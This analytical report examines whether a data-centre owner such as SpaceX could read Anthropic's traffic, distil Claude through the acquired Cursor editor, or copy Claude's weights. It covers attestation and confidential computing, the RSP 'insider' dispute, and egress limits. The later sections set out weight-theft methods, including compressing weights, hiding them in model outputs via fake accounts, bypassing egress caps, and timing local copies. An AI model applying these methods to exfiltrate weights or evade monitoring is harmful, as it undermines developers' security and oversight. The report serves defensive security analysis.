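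Stripping identities also has a weakness, because people identify themselves in their prompts through email signatures, file names, addresses and the names of colleagues. An owner with bulk access could search all the conversations for the senator's name, or have his own AI model pick out those of someone who works in her office. Anonymity would protect a person asking for a recipe far better than an engineer pasting in a document with her employer's name on every page.

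### Designs that stop the operator choosing a target

For rented machines, Chrapek and colleagues propose decrypting users' messages inside protected hardware. The AI company asks the host for a server with this protection. The server's chip produces a public key and a signed report (an attestation) of the software the server is running. The AI company checks the report before releasing the keys that decrypt the model. The user's connection runs directly to the protected area, so the host carries the traffic but never has a key to it. The user's own software can also check the report before sending anything.

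This protection was worked out for models that fit on one server. Frontier models are usually spread over many chips and often several machines, all of which would need the same protection. It also depends on the chip keeping its owner out, which chips have not always done.

Apple went further with Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple owns the servers, and the design is meant to keep out its own staff as well as intruders. For each request, the device first checks that a small set of servers is running software that Apple has listed in a public log, where outside researchers can inspect it. The device then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. The servers have no remote login for administrators, and they delete the request after answering it.

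Apple added further measures to stop anyone from singling out a user. Requests pass through a relay that another company runs, which hides the device's internet address. The device also presents a token, signed by Apple, that proves it belongs to a genuine customer, but Apple cannot link the token to the person who received it. The load balancer therefore has no information about who sent a request when it assigns a server, so an attacker who controls a few servers cannot direct a chosen person's requests to them. Apple promises that reaching a particular user would require attacking the whole system, which would be much harder to hide.

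This doesn't stop an attacker from reading whatever happens to reach a compromised server, and the text may still name its writer. Users also have to trust Apple a good deal, because it makes the phone, the chip and the server software. In Memphis, Anthropic writes the app, Nvidia makes the accelerators and SpaceX owns the building. A company that owned only the building would have a harder time corrupting every part of such a system. The approach doesn't require Apple's chips. In 2025 Meta built something similar for WhatsApp with AMD processors and Nvidia accelerators.

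Anthropic reviews some conversations to enforce its usage rules. That would be difficult if it copied Apple's design completely, because it could not tell which messages came from the same account. However, it could keep account identities at its own front end and withhold them from the host. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has said whether they do this.

### What the traffic would be worth

From metadata, the owner would learn only a little more than any landlord can see of a tenant's business, perhaps including which model Anthropic's customers prefer. To learn what Anthropic is planning, he would need the content of conversations. The best source would be Anthropic's own employees, who use Claude to write much of the company's code. Anthropic can protect itself more easily than it can protect its customers, by running its employees' requests on other hosts' machines.

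The owner would also need to read the content of conversations to learn customers' secrets. Companies give Claude source code, contracts, unpublished financial results and details of security flaws, any of which could be valuable to an owner with interests in many industries. Musk also runs Tesla and X, so some of Claude's business customers are likely to be his competitors. With bulk access, he could search for the names of companies or products without knowing in advance which users to look for.

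The value of political intelligence depends more on whom it comes from. A draft speech could be valuable if it came from a senator's office, but probably not if it came from a stranger. Metadata alone could also do harm here, if it showed that a particular office had begun asking about a sensitive subject. But the owner would have to link the traffic to a person, which is easier for someone watching the office's own internet connection than for the host of a distant data centre.

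For distillation, the owner would need a large volume of conversations but would not need to know who the users were. Traffic taken from inside the servers could be better material than anything a customer can buy. Several AI companies, including Anthropic, show users only a summary of the reasoning a model writes before it answers, partly to make copying harder, but the full reasoning is in the server's memory.

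## Can an owner learn a rival's model by buying the companies that use it?

An owner who wants a rival model's answers as training material may be able to get them without getting into a server, by buying a company that uses the model. Many companies build products on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A user types into the company's app, which adds instructions and forwards the prompt to the supplier, and the answer comes back the same way. The company has to handle readable text to do this, and both its customers and its supplier have agreed to that. When someone buys the company, its contracts normally continue. The buyer then controls a business that handles the text every day and may have kept some of it.

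A company that uses the model knows which customer sent each prompt and can see what the customer did with the answer. A coding tool, for example, can record whether a programmer kept, rewrote or deleted the suggested code. A data centre's host reading a server's memory would learn this only if the user's next message revealed it.

### SpaceX buys Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, made by Anysphere. When Cursor and SpaceX announced a partnership in April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anysphere ran its own model, Composer 2, alongside models from outside suppliers. In June SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in stock, about 2% of SpaceX's market value that week. According to Fortune (2026), the aim was to get a strong coding agent to compete with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. That aim is enough to explain the purchase, and there is no public evidence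 that SpaceX has trained Grok on answers from rivals' models obtained through Cursor.

SpaceX and Cursor were working together months before the sale closed on 14 August. SpaceX said in June that its AI division had been training a model jointly with Cursor "for the past few months". In July the two companies released Grok 4.5 together and offered it on every Cursor plan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). The Information reported that Musk called the model "roughly comparable" to Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

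So a competing AI developer spent months building a model with a company that was still passing other suppliers' outputs to its users. Neither partner has published what the joint model was trained on. Cursor had plenty of material that did not depend on OpenAI or Anthropic, including Composer 2, so the timing alone is not evidence of distillation. But it does show that a supplier may act too late if it waits for a sale to close.

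### OpenAI gives notice, then changes its mind

On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. Existing models would stay available until then, but Cursor would not get Astra, OpenAI's next model. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explains that it "cannot be confident" SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service.

OpenAI based this on two earlier episodes. It wrote that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. It also argued that as its models become more capable, it has more responsibility for how customers use them.

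The statement does not describe the Twitter breach. It probably refers to December 2022, when Musk announced that he had paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's data for training. If so, Musk's company withheld something it had agreed to supply, which is different from misusing something it had received. That bears on whether he honours contracts, but it is weak evidence about what he would do with a rival's outputs. OpenAI was also not a neutral source, since it had spent the spring fighting Musk's $150 billion lawsuit, which a jury rejected because he had filed too late.

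Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Musk replied on X, "I couldn't care less", and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. It also reports that Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter.

By contrast, Tom Brown said within hours of OpenAI's announcement that Anthropic planned to increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had been more cautious in June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, another coding tool. It cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at a few days' notice, and co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

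The obvious difference in 2026 is that Anthropic was renting its rival's data centres. Anthropic was already running Claude's weights on SpaceX's hardware, so it may have seen little added risk in letting SpaceX's editor display Claude's answers. It may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with SpaceX, or to gain the customers OpenAI was giving up.

OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement to keep its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The deal also widens access to Astra, the model that OpenAI had refused to supply in August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams had made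 it possible (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026).

These protections could be substantial. For example, the companies might have arranged for SpaceX to store none of OpenAI's answers, or for OpenAI to audit what SpaceX stores. The protections could also be little more than firmer wording. OpenAI's public remarks are too general to show which is true. It also had a commercial reason to return to a tool that many programmers use.

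### What Musk admitted in court

When Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI on 30 April 2026, an OpenAI lawyer asked whether xAI had ever "distilled" OpenAI's technology. Musk answered, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies", and said that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models. He later added, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI." TechRound takes these quotations from reports by the New York Times and Reuters.

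This is an admission that xAI used OpenAI's technology in training. OpenAI goes further and writes that Musk admitted violating its terms of service, but he does not mention the terms in the quoted exchange. OpenAI can reasonably argue that training a competing model this way breaks those terms, which it says resemble xAI's own, but that is its own conclusion from the testimony. In the quoted exchange, Musk also does not say which Grok models were involved, how much data xAI used or how it got the data.

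His remark about validation makes the admission harder to interpret, because the word could describe two different practices. A developer might compare its own model's scores with a rival's on the same test, which transfers nothing from the rival's model. Or it might use the rival's model to grade thousands of answers from its own model and then train on the grades, which transfers some of the rival model's judgement.

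The testimony concerns a time before SpaceX owned Cursor. xAI could have distilled OpenAI's models through ordinary accounts, so an owner does not need to spend $60 billion to do it. A purchase does give him a steady supply of real users' problems and a legitimate reason to handle the rival model's answers.

### How a model learns from another's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on answers from another, called the teacher. The developer first needs prompts to send to the teacher. An outsider has to invent them or have another model write them, whereas the owner of a coding tool has requests from working programmers. The developer then records the teacher's answers and discards the bad ones. Bad answers are easier to identify when they are code, because a computer can run the code and check whether it passes its tests.

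The developer then trains the student to produce the answers that are left. The student is usually a capable model already, so it does not have to learn English or Python from the teacher. For each token in a recorded answer, the student calculates how likely it would have been to write that token, given the prompt and the answer so far. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total

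L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and q is the probability the student gave it. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 10%, that token adds about 2.3 to the total. At 90% it adds only about 0.1. Over many examples, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written, including in answer to prompts that neither has seen before.

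A student model learns more from each example if distillation uses the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Suppose the teacher is writing a program and gives "return" a 60% chance of being the next word, "yield" 30% and "raise" 10%. The finished answer contains only "return", but a student trained on all three probabilities also learns that "yield" was a reasonable alternative. The buyer of a coding tool would normally have only the text.

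| Who is distilling | Prompts available | Teacher's reasoning | Teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer with ordinary accounts | Ones it writes itself | Often only a summary | Few or none |
| The owner of a coding tool | Its users' real requests | Often only a summary | Few or none |
| A host that has got into the servers | Whatever reaches those servers | In full | In memory, briefly |
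| Someone with a copy of the weights | Any | In full | All of them |

The owner of a popular tool is unlikely to run short of examples. If 100,000 programmers each made 50 requests a day, he would have 450 million answers after 90 days. How many he needs depends on what he wants to teach his own model. Learning a narrow habit, such as laying out code in a certain style, takes far fewer examples than learning to find faults in unfamiliar software.

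### Why an imitation falls short of a copy

A student model trained on a coding tool's traffic would learn little about medicine or law, because the tool's users mostly ask about code. The traffic would also contain few examples of the teacher model's rarest abilities, which may be the most valuable ones. An owner could fill the gaps by sending his own prompts, but he would have to know what to ask, and the supplier might notice.

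The answers may also leave out the work that produced them. A teacher might try six approaches to a bug before it finds one that works, and then show the user only a two-line fix. The student can copy that fix without learning how to search for the next one. Training on confident answers that depend on facts the student hasn't learned can also teach it to sound confident when it is guessing.

These problems matter less in programming than in most subjects, because the student model can keep training after the imitation ends. It can attempt new tasks, run the tests and learn from the attempts that pass. Distillation then serves as a head start, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the finished model's ability came from the teacher. Musk's comparison of Grok 4.5 with Opus 4.7 is therefore weak evidence about distillation. Even if the comparison is accurate, SpaceX had enormous computing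 power and Cursor's data, and could have reached that level without a rival's answers.

Someone who copies the weights has the teacher model itself, including abilities that no customer has used. He can ask it any number of questions without paying the supplier or being watched by it, and can train a student model on all of its probabilities. A distiller has to do a great deal of work to get a less complete model, but he doesn't have to move terabytes out of a guarded server, and he may be able to present the work as ordinary product development.

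### What could stop the buyer

Terms of service are the usual protection against distillation, but Musk's testimony that the practice is normal across the industry suggests that they achieve little by themselves. A supplier also has trouble proving a breach, because the evidence is in the other company's training data. OpenAI could point to an admission only because Musk had sued it and had to answer its lawyer's questions.

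A change-of-control clause lets a company end a contract if the other party gets a new owner. OpenAI had one in its contract with Cursor, and without it OpenAI might have had to keep supplying a competitor until the contract expired. OpenAI could use the clause only for a limited time after the sale. It wrote that it had chosen the latest date it could, 12 November, which was exactly 90 days after the sale closed, so the limit was probably 90 days.

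The clause worked as intended, but it left large gaps. It did not cover the months of joint training before the sale closed. OpenAI's existing models also stayed in the editor throughout the notice period, so a company SpaceX owned kept receiving their answers. Ending a contract also does not delete answers the buyer has already stored. The supplier would need a separate promise to delete them, and a way to check that the buyer had done so. AI companies could ask for the same kind of clause in a data-centre lease, in case a competitor buys the building.

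If a limit on data retention makes a coding tool delete each answer once the user has received it, a buyer inherits no archive. The buyer can still start keeping answers after the takeover, unless the tool's contracts with its customers and suppliers prevent it. Even an honest company would find it hard to separate a supplier's outputs from its customers' work. When a programmer accepts Claude's code, it becomes part of the programmer's own files, and the editor may send those files to a different model with the next request. A rule against training on a supplier's outputs would have to cover that code too.

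Suppliers can look for distillation in their traffic, for instance by searching for groups of accounts that send huge numbers of prompts and work systematically through one subject after another. This could catch an outsider, but not the owner of a coding tool who keeps the answers his users asked for, because he sends no extra requests. A supplier could instead plant a faint statistical pattern in its model's choice of words and later test a rival's model for it, but this is harder with code, which leaves less freedom in the choice of words than prose does.

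The supplier could also try to keep the text away from the tool's servers by sending answers straight to the user's computer. Before the new agreement, developers who wanted OpenAI's models in Cursor after the cutoff could have used their own OpenAI accounts, at standard prices. That changes who pays for the answers, but the editor, which SpaceX writes, still has to display them. If the editor secretly sent copies to SpaceX, outside researchers would be more likely to notice than if the copying happened on a server, because they can inspect software that runs on their own machines.

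Cutting off supply is the only measure that does not depend on the buyer's honesty, at least for answers he has not yet received. Constantin points out that European rules on switching between cloud companies protect only customers who choose to leave a provider, not those whose provider drops them. The main obstacle is commercial. When OpenAI announced its withdrawal, Anthropic offered more of Claude the same day, so SpaceX would still have had a frontier model's answers passing through its editor. A supplier that withdraws alone mostly loses sales. It can use the threat of withdrawal to bargain for better terms, as OpenAI apparently did, but a determined buyer can still learn from another company's model unless the other suppliers refuse him too.

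## Could the owner copy the model's weights?

An owner who wants the model itself, rather than an imitation trained on its answers, has to copy its weights from machines that run the tenant's software. Unlike a hacker, the owner can send people to those machines. In November 2025, six months before the SpaceX deal, security specialists and Anthropic's staff argued publicly about whether this physical access would be enough. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, started the argument with a post about Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

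### Habryka's argument

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), he argues that a model's weights are at most as secure as the company that hosts them. He gets there in three steps:

1. Claude's weights are in ordinary data centres. Amazon and Google sell Claude in many regions of their clouds, which suggests that they keep copies in many buildings, and Microsoft had just announced that it would sell Claude too. Habryka saw no sign of the extra precautions that hosts take with governments' secret data.
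2. A senior executive at any of the three can give a team physical access to the machines. Anthropic probably has no cameras in the buildings and no entry records that the host could not alter. Even if it had them, the host could mislead it about which machines it was using.
3. Physical access defeats the protection of an ordinary server. Skilled people with unlimited access to a running machine can usually get at what is in its memory. Anthropic had itself published a paper on what a data centre would need in order to resist this, and Habryka notes that most of those measures were not standard practice.

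The first step is hard to dispute, because a model can run only where its weights are present. The second roughly describes what an executive is. Most of the disagreement is about the third step.

Habryka's main complaint was that Anthropic had broken a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy required a set of protections called ASL-3. In the version then in force, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and its list of those attackers included corporate espionage teams. Habryka reasoned that this must include teams at the three companies that already had the weights in their buildings. He thought Anthropic's use of these hosts was inconsistent with its policy,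 but not reckless.

He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. That year has passed without public evidence of an attempt, but he had thought one unlikely, and a successful theft might not have become public.

Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, objected on X that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka answered with a hypothetical case in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude raised its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points, and the chance of being caught was below 10%. The theft would be worth about 3% of the company's value on average. At a 10% chance of being caught, it would be worthwhile unless exposure cost the company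 more than 30% of its value. Hodak replied that executives do not weigh felonies this way, and Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain.

Habryka's 6% estimate does not apply to an owner like Musk, because it is about the behaviour of three companies whose executives answer to boards.

### What Anthropic's staff and others replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models and had made no exceptions for the three clouds. When Habryka asked him directly whether those protections would stop an executive at a cloud provider, Clinton answered that an amendment to the policy in May 2025 had dealt with the concern.

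Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that the threat was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and he thought executives were unlikely to approve a theft until AI was far more capable. His main worry about models at that level was terrorists, acting alone or in small groups. A theft by Google or Amazon would add little to that danger. This is a reasonable way to set priorities for preventing weapons attacks, but it leaves open whether the host could take the weights.

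Much of the argument was about the word "insider". The May 2025 amendment removed "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers Anthropic promised to resist. The policy defines them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, so "sophisticated" refers to their access, not their skill. Karnofsky took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies, and cited an American government definition. Habryka took it to mean people who work for Anthropic. He estimated that, on Karnofsky's reading, the promise would not cover attacks by 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers would expect that number to be 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought Habryka's estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 was far too high.

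Anthropic's wording supports Habryka. The definition is in a footnote to the words "internal employees". Anthropic justified the amendment in the policy's change log, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by citing the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Neither passage mentions hosts.

Karnofsky then wrote that he had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he did not know why the footnote referred to systems. On this reading, Anthropic has promised to stop a host's technician who can reach the server but has no permission to see the weights. He believed Anthropic was well protected against such technicians, though he did not know every detail of how it had vetted its hosts. Habryka thought this unlikely, and the exchange ended there.

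Another commenter argued that Habryka had confused being physically near a server with having access to it, and cited Amazon's Nitro system, the hardware and software under its rented servers. Amazon built Nitro so that no employee can log in and read a customer's data. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. He thought that a team of only modest skill could get the weights from a typical rack while it was running Claude.

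Nitro is good evidence that a technician, or even a senior manager, could not copy the weights while working within the system as Amazon built it. It is weaker evidence that Amazon could not copy them if its leadership ordered it, because Amazon designs the hardware and writes its software, so its own engineers could change either. NCC Group's findings about Nitro do not apply to SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, and nothing public indicates that SpaceX has an equivalent system there.

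Neither side has settled whether a determined host could copy the weights. Anthropic's staff gave their judgement without the details outsiders would need to check it, which Habryka accepted as normal in security. Habryka argued from the general record of physical attacks and did not demonstrate one on a machine running Claude. For ordinary servers, his third step is still better supported than the staff's position, because hardware makers rarely claim that their products can withstand someone who has the machine, the time and the expertise.

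### What Anthropic has promised about its hosts

Anthropic's published commitments have become less specific about hosts since 2025. Its May 2025 policy required it to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 standard even in a partner's data centres. In its report on implementing the standard, Anthropic said that partners must have security controls equivalent to its own, including multi-factor authentication, audit logs, penetration tests, protection against insiders, and approval before anyone gets access to a deployed model.

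The host's own staff would carry out most of these controls, so they would hinder a rogue technician more than an owner. In the same report, Anthropic lists attacks on cloud companies as a possible route, but not attacks by those companies. The entry on physical attacks covers office break-ins and pressure on employees, but does not mention data centres.

Habryka had suggested that Anthropic repair the policy by openly exempting the major hosts, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it. Anthropic did none of these. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the July 2026 version, apparently still in force, no longer lists which attackers are in or out of scope, so it no longer addresses whether a host's staff are insiders. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but makes no specific commitment about the companies that own the computers.

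The current policy is stricter about AI that could automate AI research. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to argue convincingly that nobody, including the strongest states, could cause a catastrophe by stealing its weights. However, companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats. If SpaceX were bound by such a regime, the recommendation would not require Anthropic to guard Claude against SpaceX. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally.

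The company's detailed plans are in a separate document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of that roadmap, records that in February the company considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. By April it had chosen two other projects. One was a small prototype of its work under extreme security, including isolated networks, and the other was a method of checking that answers come from the right weights, which would help against tampering but not against copying. In October, Anthropic reported that its work on the prototype had not focused on physical security.

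On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added data-centre physical security and "platform security" to a list of improvements it aims mostly to complete by July 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). It said both matter more as its own data centres and its "bare-metal deployments" grow. This fits the guess that Anthropic rents bare metal in Memphis, but it did not name SpaceX. The deadline falls more than a year after the SpaceX deal began, and after the first dates on which Anthropic could leave both agreements, though an unfinished goal does not prove that today's protection is weak.

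OpenAI has described this threat in more detail, though as advice to the industry and not as a promise. In May 2024 it called for accelerators that keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip. It also proposed data-centre rules against insiders, such as making staff work in pairs and banning devices that can store data. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND's security levels for models with dangerous capabilities. Google has had less reason to worry about a host because it owns most of the machines that run Gemini, but it would have more reason if it ran Gemini on the machines it rents from SpaceX. Neither company appears to have promised that its weights are safe from a host's own executives.

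### Limits on how fast data can leave

An egress limit relies on a model's weights being much larger than its answers. If the tenant caps outgoing traffic just above what users need, a thief who has broken into the server can still copy the weights, but only slowly, which makes detection more likely. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025. It called them preliminary and expected to eventually tighten them enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights undetected. It has not published the rates it allows.

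Compression weakens this defence by shrinking the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, worked out how much time a thief could save. Their thief has broken into a server from outside and has to hide the weights inside the model's ordinary answers, which fake customer accounts then collect. The number of days this takes is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

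where M is the size of the model, c is the fraction of it left after compression, E is the data each user receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the chance of detection is p per day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

Brown and colleagues estimated these quantities for a model of 1.8 trillion weights, roughly the believed size of GPT-4. They assumed that the thief had up to 200,000 accounts and hid data in a tenth of the output, with a 0.1% chance of detection each day. With text-only answers, the theft takes 6,000 days and has a 0.25% chance of success. Compressing the file to a thirty-second of its size cuts the time to about 188 days and raises the chance of success to 83%. If each user also receives one image a day, the time falls from about 118 days to under four. These numbers are alarming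 mainly because of the assumed daily chance of detection, which is a guess and does not rise when the thief sends more data.

The compression works because a thief, unlike a company that compresses a model to run it cheaply, does not need the smaller version to work well straight away. The thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with the nearest entries in a short list of typical patterns, so the file only had to record which entry replaced each group. They then retrained the model on ordinary text.

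The paper reports compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", but its tests of working models only cover compression near the low end of that range. A small model with 1.5 billion weights scored 54.9% on a general-knowledge test after compression and repair training, down from 56.5%. Compression cut its file from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, a factor of about 14. The repair training used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A larger model, with 7 billion weights, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at roughly tenfold compression, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The figures above 100 come from a model with 70 billion weights. For that model, the researchers measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, but did not test whether the model still worked.

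The saving may also be smaller for models in commercial use, because companies often run them already compressed. If a server holds weights at 4 bits each, compressing them to 1.15 bits makes the file only about three and a half times smaller. Even so, defenders who rely on a theft taking months have to allow for one that takes weeks or days.

### Why the owner does not need the network

Brown and colleagues assume that the thief "is not a physical insider" and so cannot copy the weights onto a USB drive. The owner's staff are physical insiders, so they don't have to hide data in a chatbot's answers or open any accounts. The cap on outgoing traffic also doesn't apply to a storage device connected inside the building.

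The table gives transfer times for one terabyte of weights, which is a trillion weights at 8 bits each. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a leak of 10 million bits a second would take 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. These times exclude getting into the machine first, which could take far longer.

| Route out of the server | One terabyte | Compressed sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden leak at 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 14 hours |
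| Ordinary office connection, 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Fast local drive, 5 gigabytes a second | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Cable inside the data centre, 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 5 seconds |

An owner using a local route can skip compression, which is the part of the problem that Brown and colleagues studied. Compressing the weights would take much longer than the few minutes it would save.

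The owner may also be able to remove the egress limit. A tenant can enforce it in its own software on each server, or in the network equipment that connects the servers to the outside. In Memphis, SpaceX's staff could presumably change that equipment's settings or connect another cable. A limit in Anthropic's software would still work after that, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who had bypassed the software to reach the hardware.

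Egress limits would still slow an owner's engineers, as they would a hacker, if the engineers got into the servers only through software. To get around the limits, he would have to send people into the data hall, which would mean telling more of his staff what he was doing.

The number of copies also helps the owner. Each working copy of a frontier model is split across a group of accelerators, and a thief needs the parts held by every accelerator in one group. If each copy of Claude took 32 chips, the roughly 325,000 chips in SpaceX's June prospectus could hold about 10,000 copies. Anthropic would have to protect every copy, because the owner could choose whichever group was easiest to reach.

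A tenant can also build defences into the weights that do not depend on how a thief takes them. Brown and colleagues tested three. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the thief's costs by only 3% to 10%. The second defence was to rearrange the weights continually so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together, but they found a way to undo this. It would not hinder an owner anyway, because he could take all the weights at once. The third was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. It survived further training and took a tenth of a second to calculate for one layer of a small model, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark cannot prevent theft, but a tenant with five hosts could use one to find out which host a stolen copy came from, if it could examine that copy's weights.

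### If the owner locks the tenant out

Musk's remark about reclaiming the compute raises the possibility that an owner might try to take the weights openly. Suppose he cuts Anthropic's connection to Memphis, leaves the power on and sends engineers to the servers. What they could get depends on where the weights are at that moment.

An encrypted copy on a disk should be useless to the owner, because a server that starts up has to request the key from the tenant's systems. Once Anthropic stops supplying the key, no server in Memphis can load the model again. This protection fails if the tenant keeps its keys in a service that the host runs, as is common in managed clouds for convenience. It also fails if the server's software leaves the key in memory after loading the model, because engineers who gained access to the memory could then decrypt the disk too.

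The accelerators are the greater risk, because they hold the weights in usable form unless the tenant uses confidential computing. Their memory loses its contents without power, so an owner who wanted the weights would have to keep the machines running. Restarting a server to get control of it would normally erase the weights from that memory.

Anthropic could program its servers to erase the weights if they lose contact with its systems for too long. With a delay of a few seconds, every network fault would erase the weights from thousands of machines, which would have to reload the model before serving anyone, but a delay of an hour would give the owner's engineers that long to copy the weights. A host that rents out virtual machines can get around this defence because its hypervisor can pause a machine along with its erasing software. On bare metal, the engineers would have to stop that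 software some other way without cutting the power. Anthropic has not said whether its servers do this.

If the erasure failed, the engineers could work on the machines for weeks with no egress limit and no need to hide. Anthropic would know immediately that something was wrong, but could do little remotely to protect the weights. Unlike a stolen password, a usable copy of the weights can't be cancelled, and it keeps working even if the tenant later changes its keys.

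An orderly end to the lease would be much safer for Anthropic. With 90 days' notice, it could move its work to other hosts, erase the disks and shut down each server itself before SpaceX took the machines back.

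## Does encrypting a model while it runs keep the owner out?

A server has to decrypt a model's weights before it can use them. Confidential computing is meant to keep the decrypted weights hidden from the host, and it is the main technical defence designed to protect against a host that might be an attacker. It works far better against attacks through the host's software than against attacks by people who can open the server, and an owner can attempt both.

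### How a chip hides data from the machine's operator

During manufacture, the chipmaker sets a secret number in tiny fuses inside the processor, where the operator's software cannot read it. The processor derives keys from this number, some for encrypting memory and others for signing statements about itself. The chipmaker issues certificates for the signing keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

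With these keys, the processor can create a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the operator can start and stop but cannot look into. In recent server chips, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine, as in Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. The processor encrypts whatever the protected software writes to main memory and decrypts it when the software reads it back, so a hypervisor that copied the memory would get only ciphertext (encrypted data). The processor also disables the debugging tools that would let an operator watch the software run.

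A remote tenant cannot see whether a server has this protection switched on, so it needs evidence from the chip. As the protected software loads, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it, a short number that would change if anyone altered the software. The chip then signs a report containing the fingerprint, which is called attestation. The tenant checks both the signature and the fingerprint before sending the server anything secret.

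The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes two limits. Attestation shows which code a server loaded, but not whether the code is correct. The design also relies on the company that houses the hardware not to attack it physically, even though it treats the same company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor. This division is sensible if the worry is a hacker or a nosy administrator, but makes little sense if the worry is an owner, who can give orders both to the people running the hypervisor and to those with physical access to the hardware.

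### How a protected model starts up

The most relevant design for a company in Anthropic's position is partly its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written with a security company, describes how to run a model on someone else's machines without showing it to them. In simplified form, one start-up goes as follows:

1. The tenant encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file where the server can reach it, perhaps on the host's own disks. It keeps the decryption key in a key service, a separate system that guards keys and decides which machines may have them.
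2. A program belonging to the host creates a protected area on the server and loads the software that will run the model. This software contains no secrets, so the host may inspect it.
3. The hardware calculates the software's fingerprint.
4. The software creates a temporary pair of keys. It keeps the private key inside the protected area and puts the public key into an attestation report, which the hardware signs together with the fingerprint.
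5. The software sends the report to the key service over an encrypted connection. The host's programs carry the messages but cannot read them.
6. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software. If both are right, it locks the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back, so that only the protected area can open it.
7. The software decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators, and the model starts answering requests.

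If the host tampered with the software in step 2, the fingerprint would change and the key service would not release the key in step 6. The host could still keep a copy of the encrypted file in case it later found the key.

The design fails if the host runs the key service, because the host could bypass the service's rules. The tenant therefore has to build and defend its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as requiring a stricter arrangement, in which the key never leaves the protected area. This is awkward because some protected areas have no permanent storage and lose everything when they restart.

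The software that runs the model must also be checked, because it handles the decrypted weights and an altered version could send them out. The paper's preferred safeguard is a reproducible build, in which the tenant and the host each compile the same source code and compare the results. If the results are identical, neither has added anything. The tenant must also remove old versions from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could load one with a known flaw, which would still pass attestation, and then exploit the flaw.

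### What Nvidia's chips protect, and at what cost

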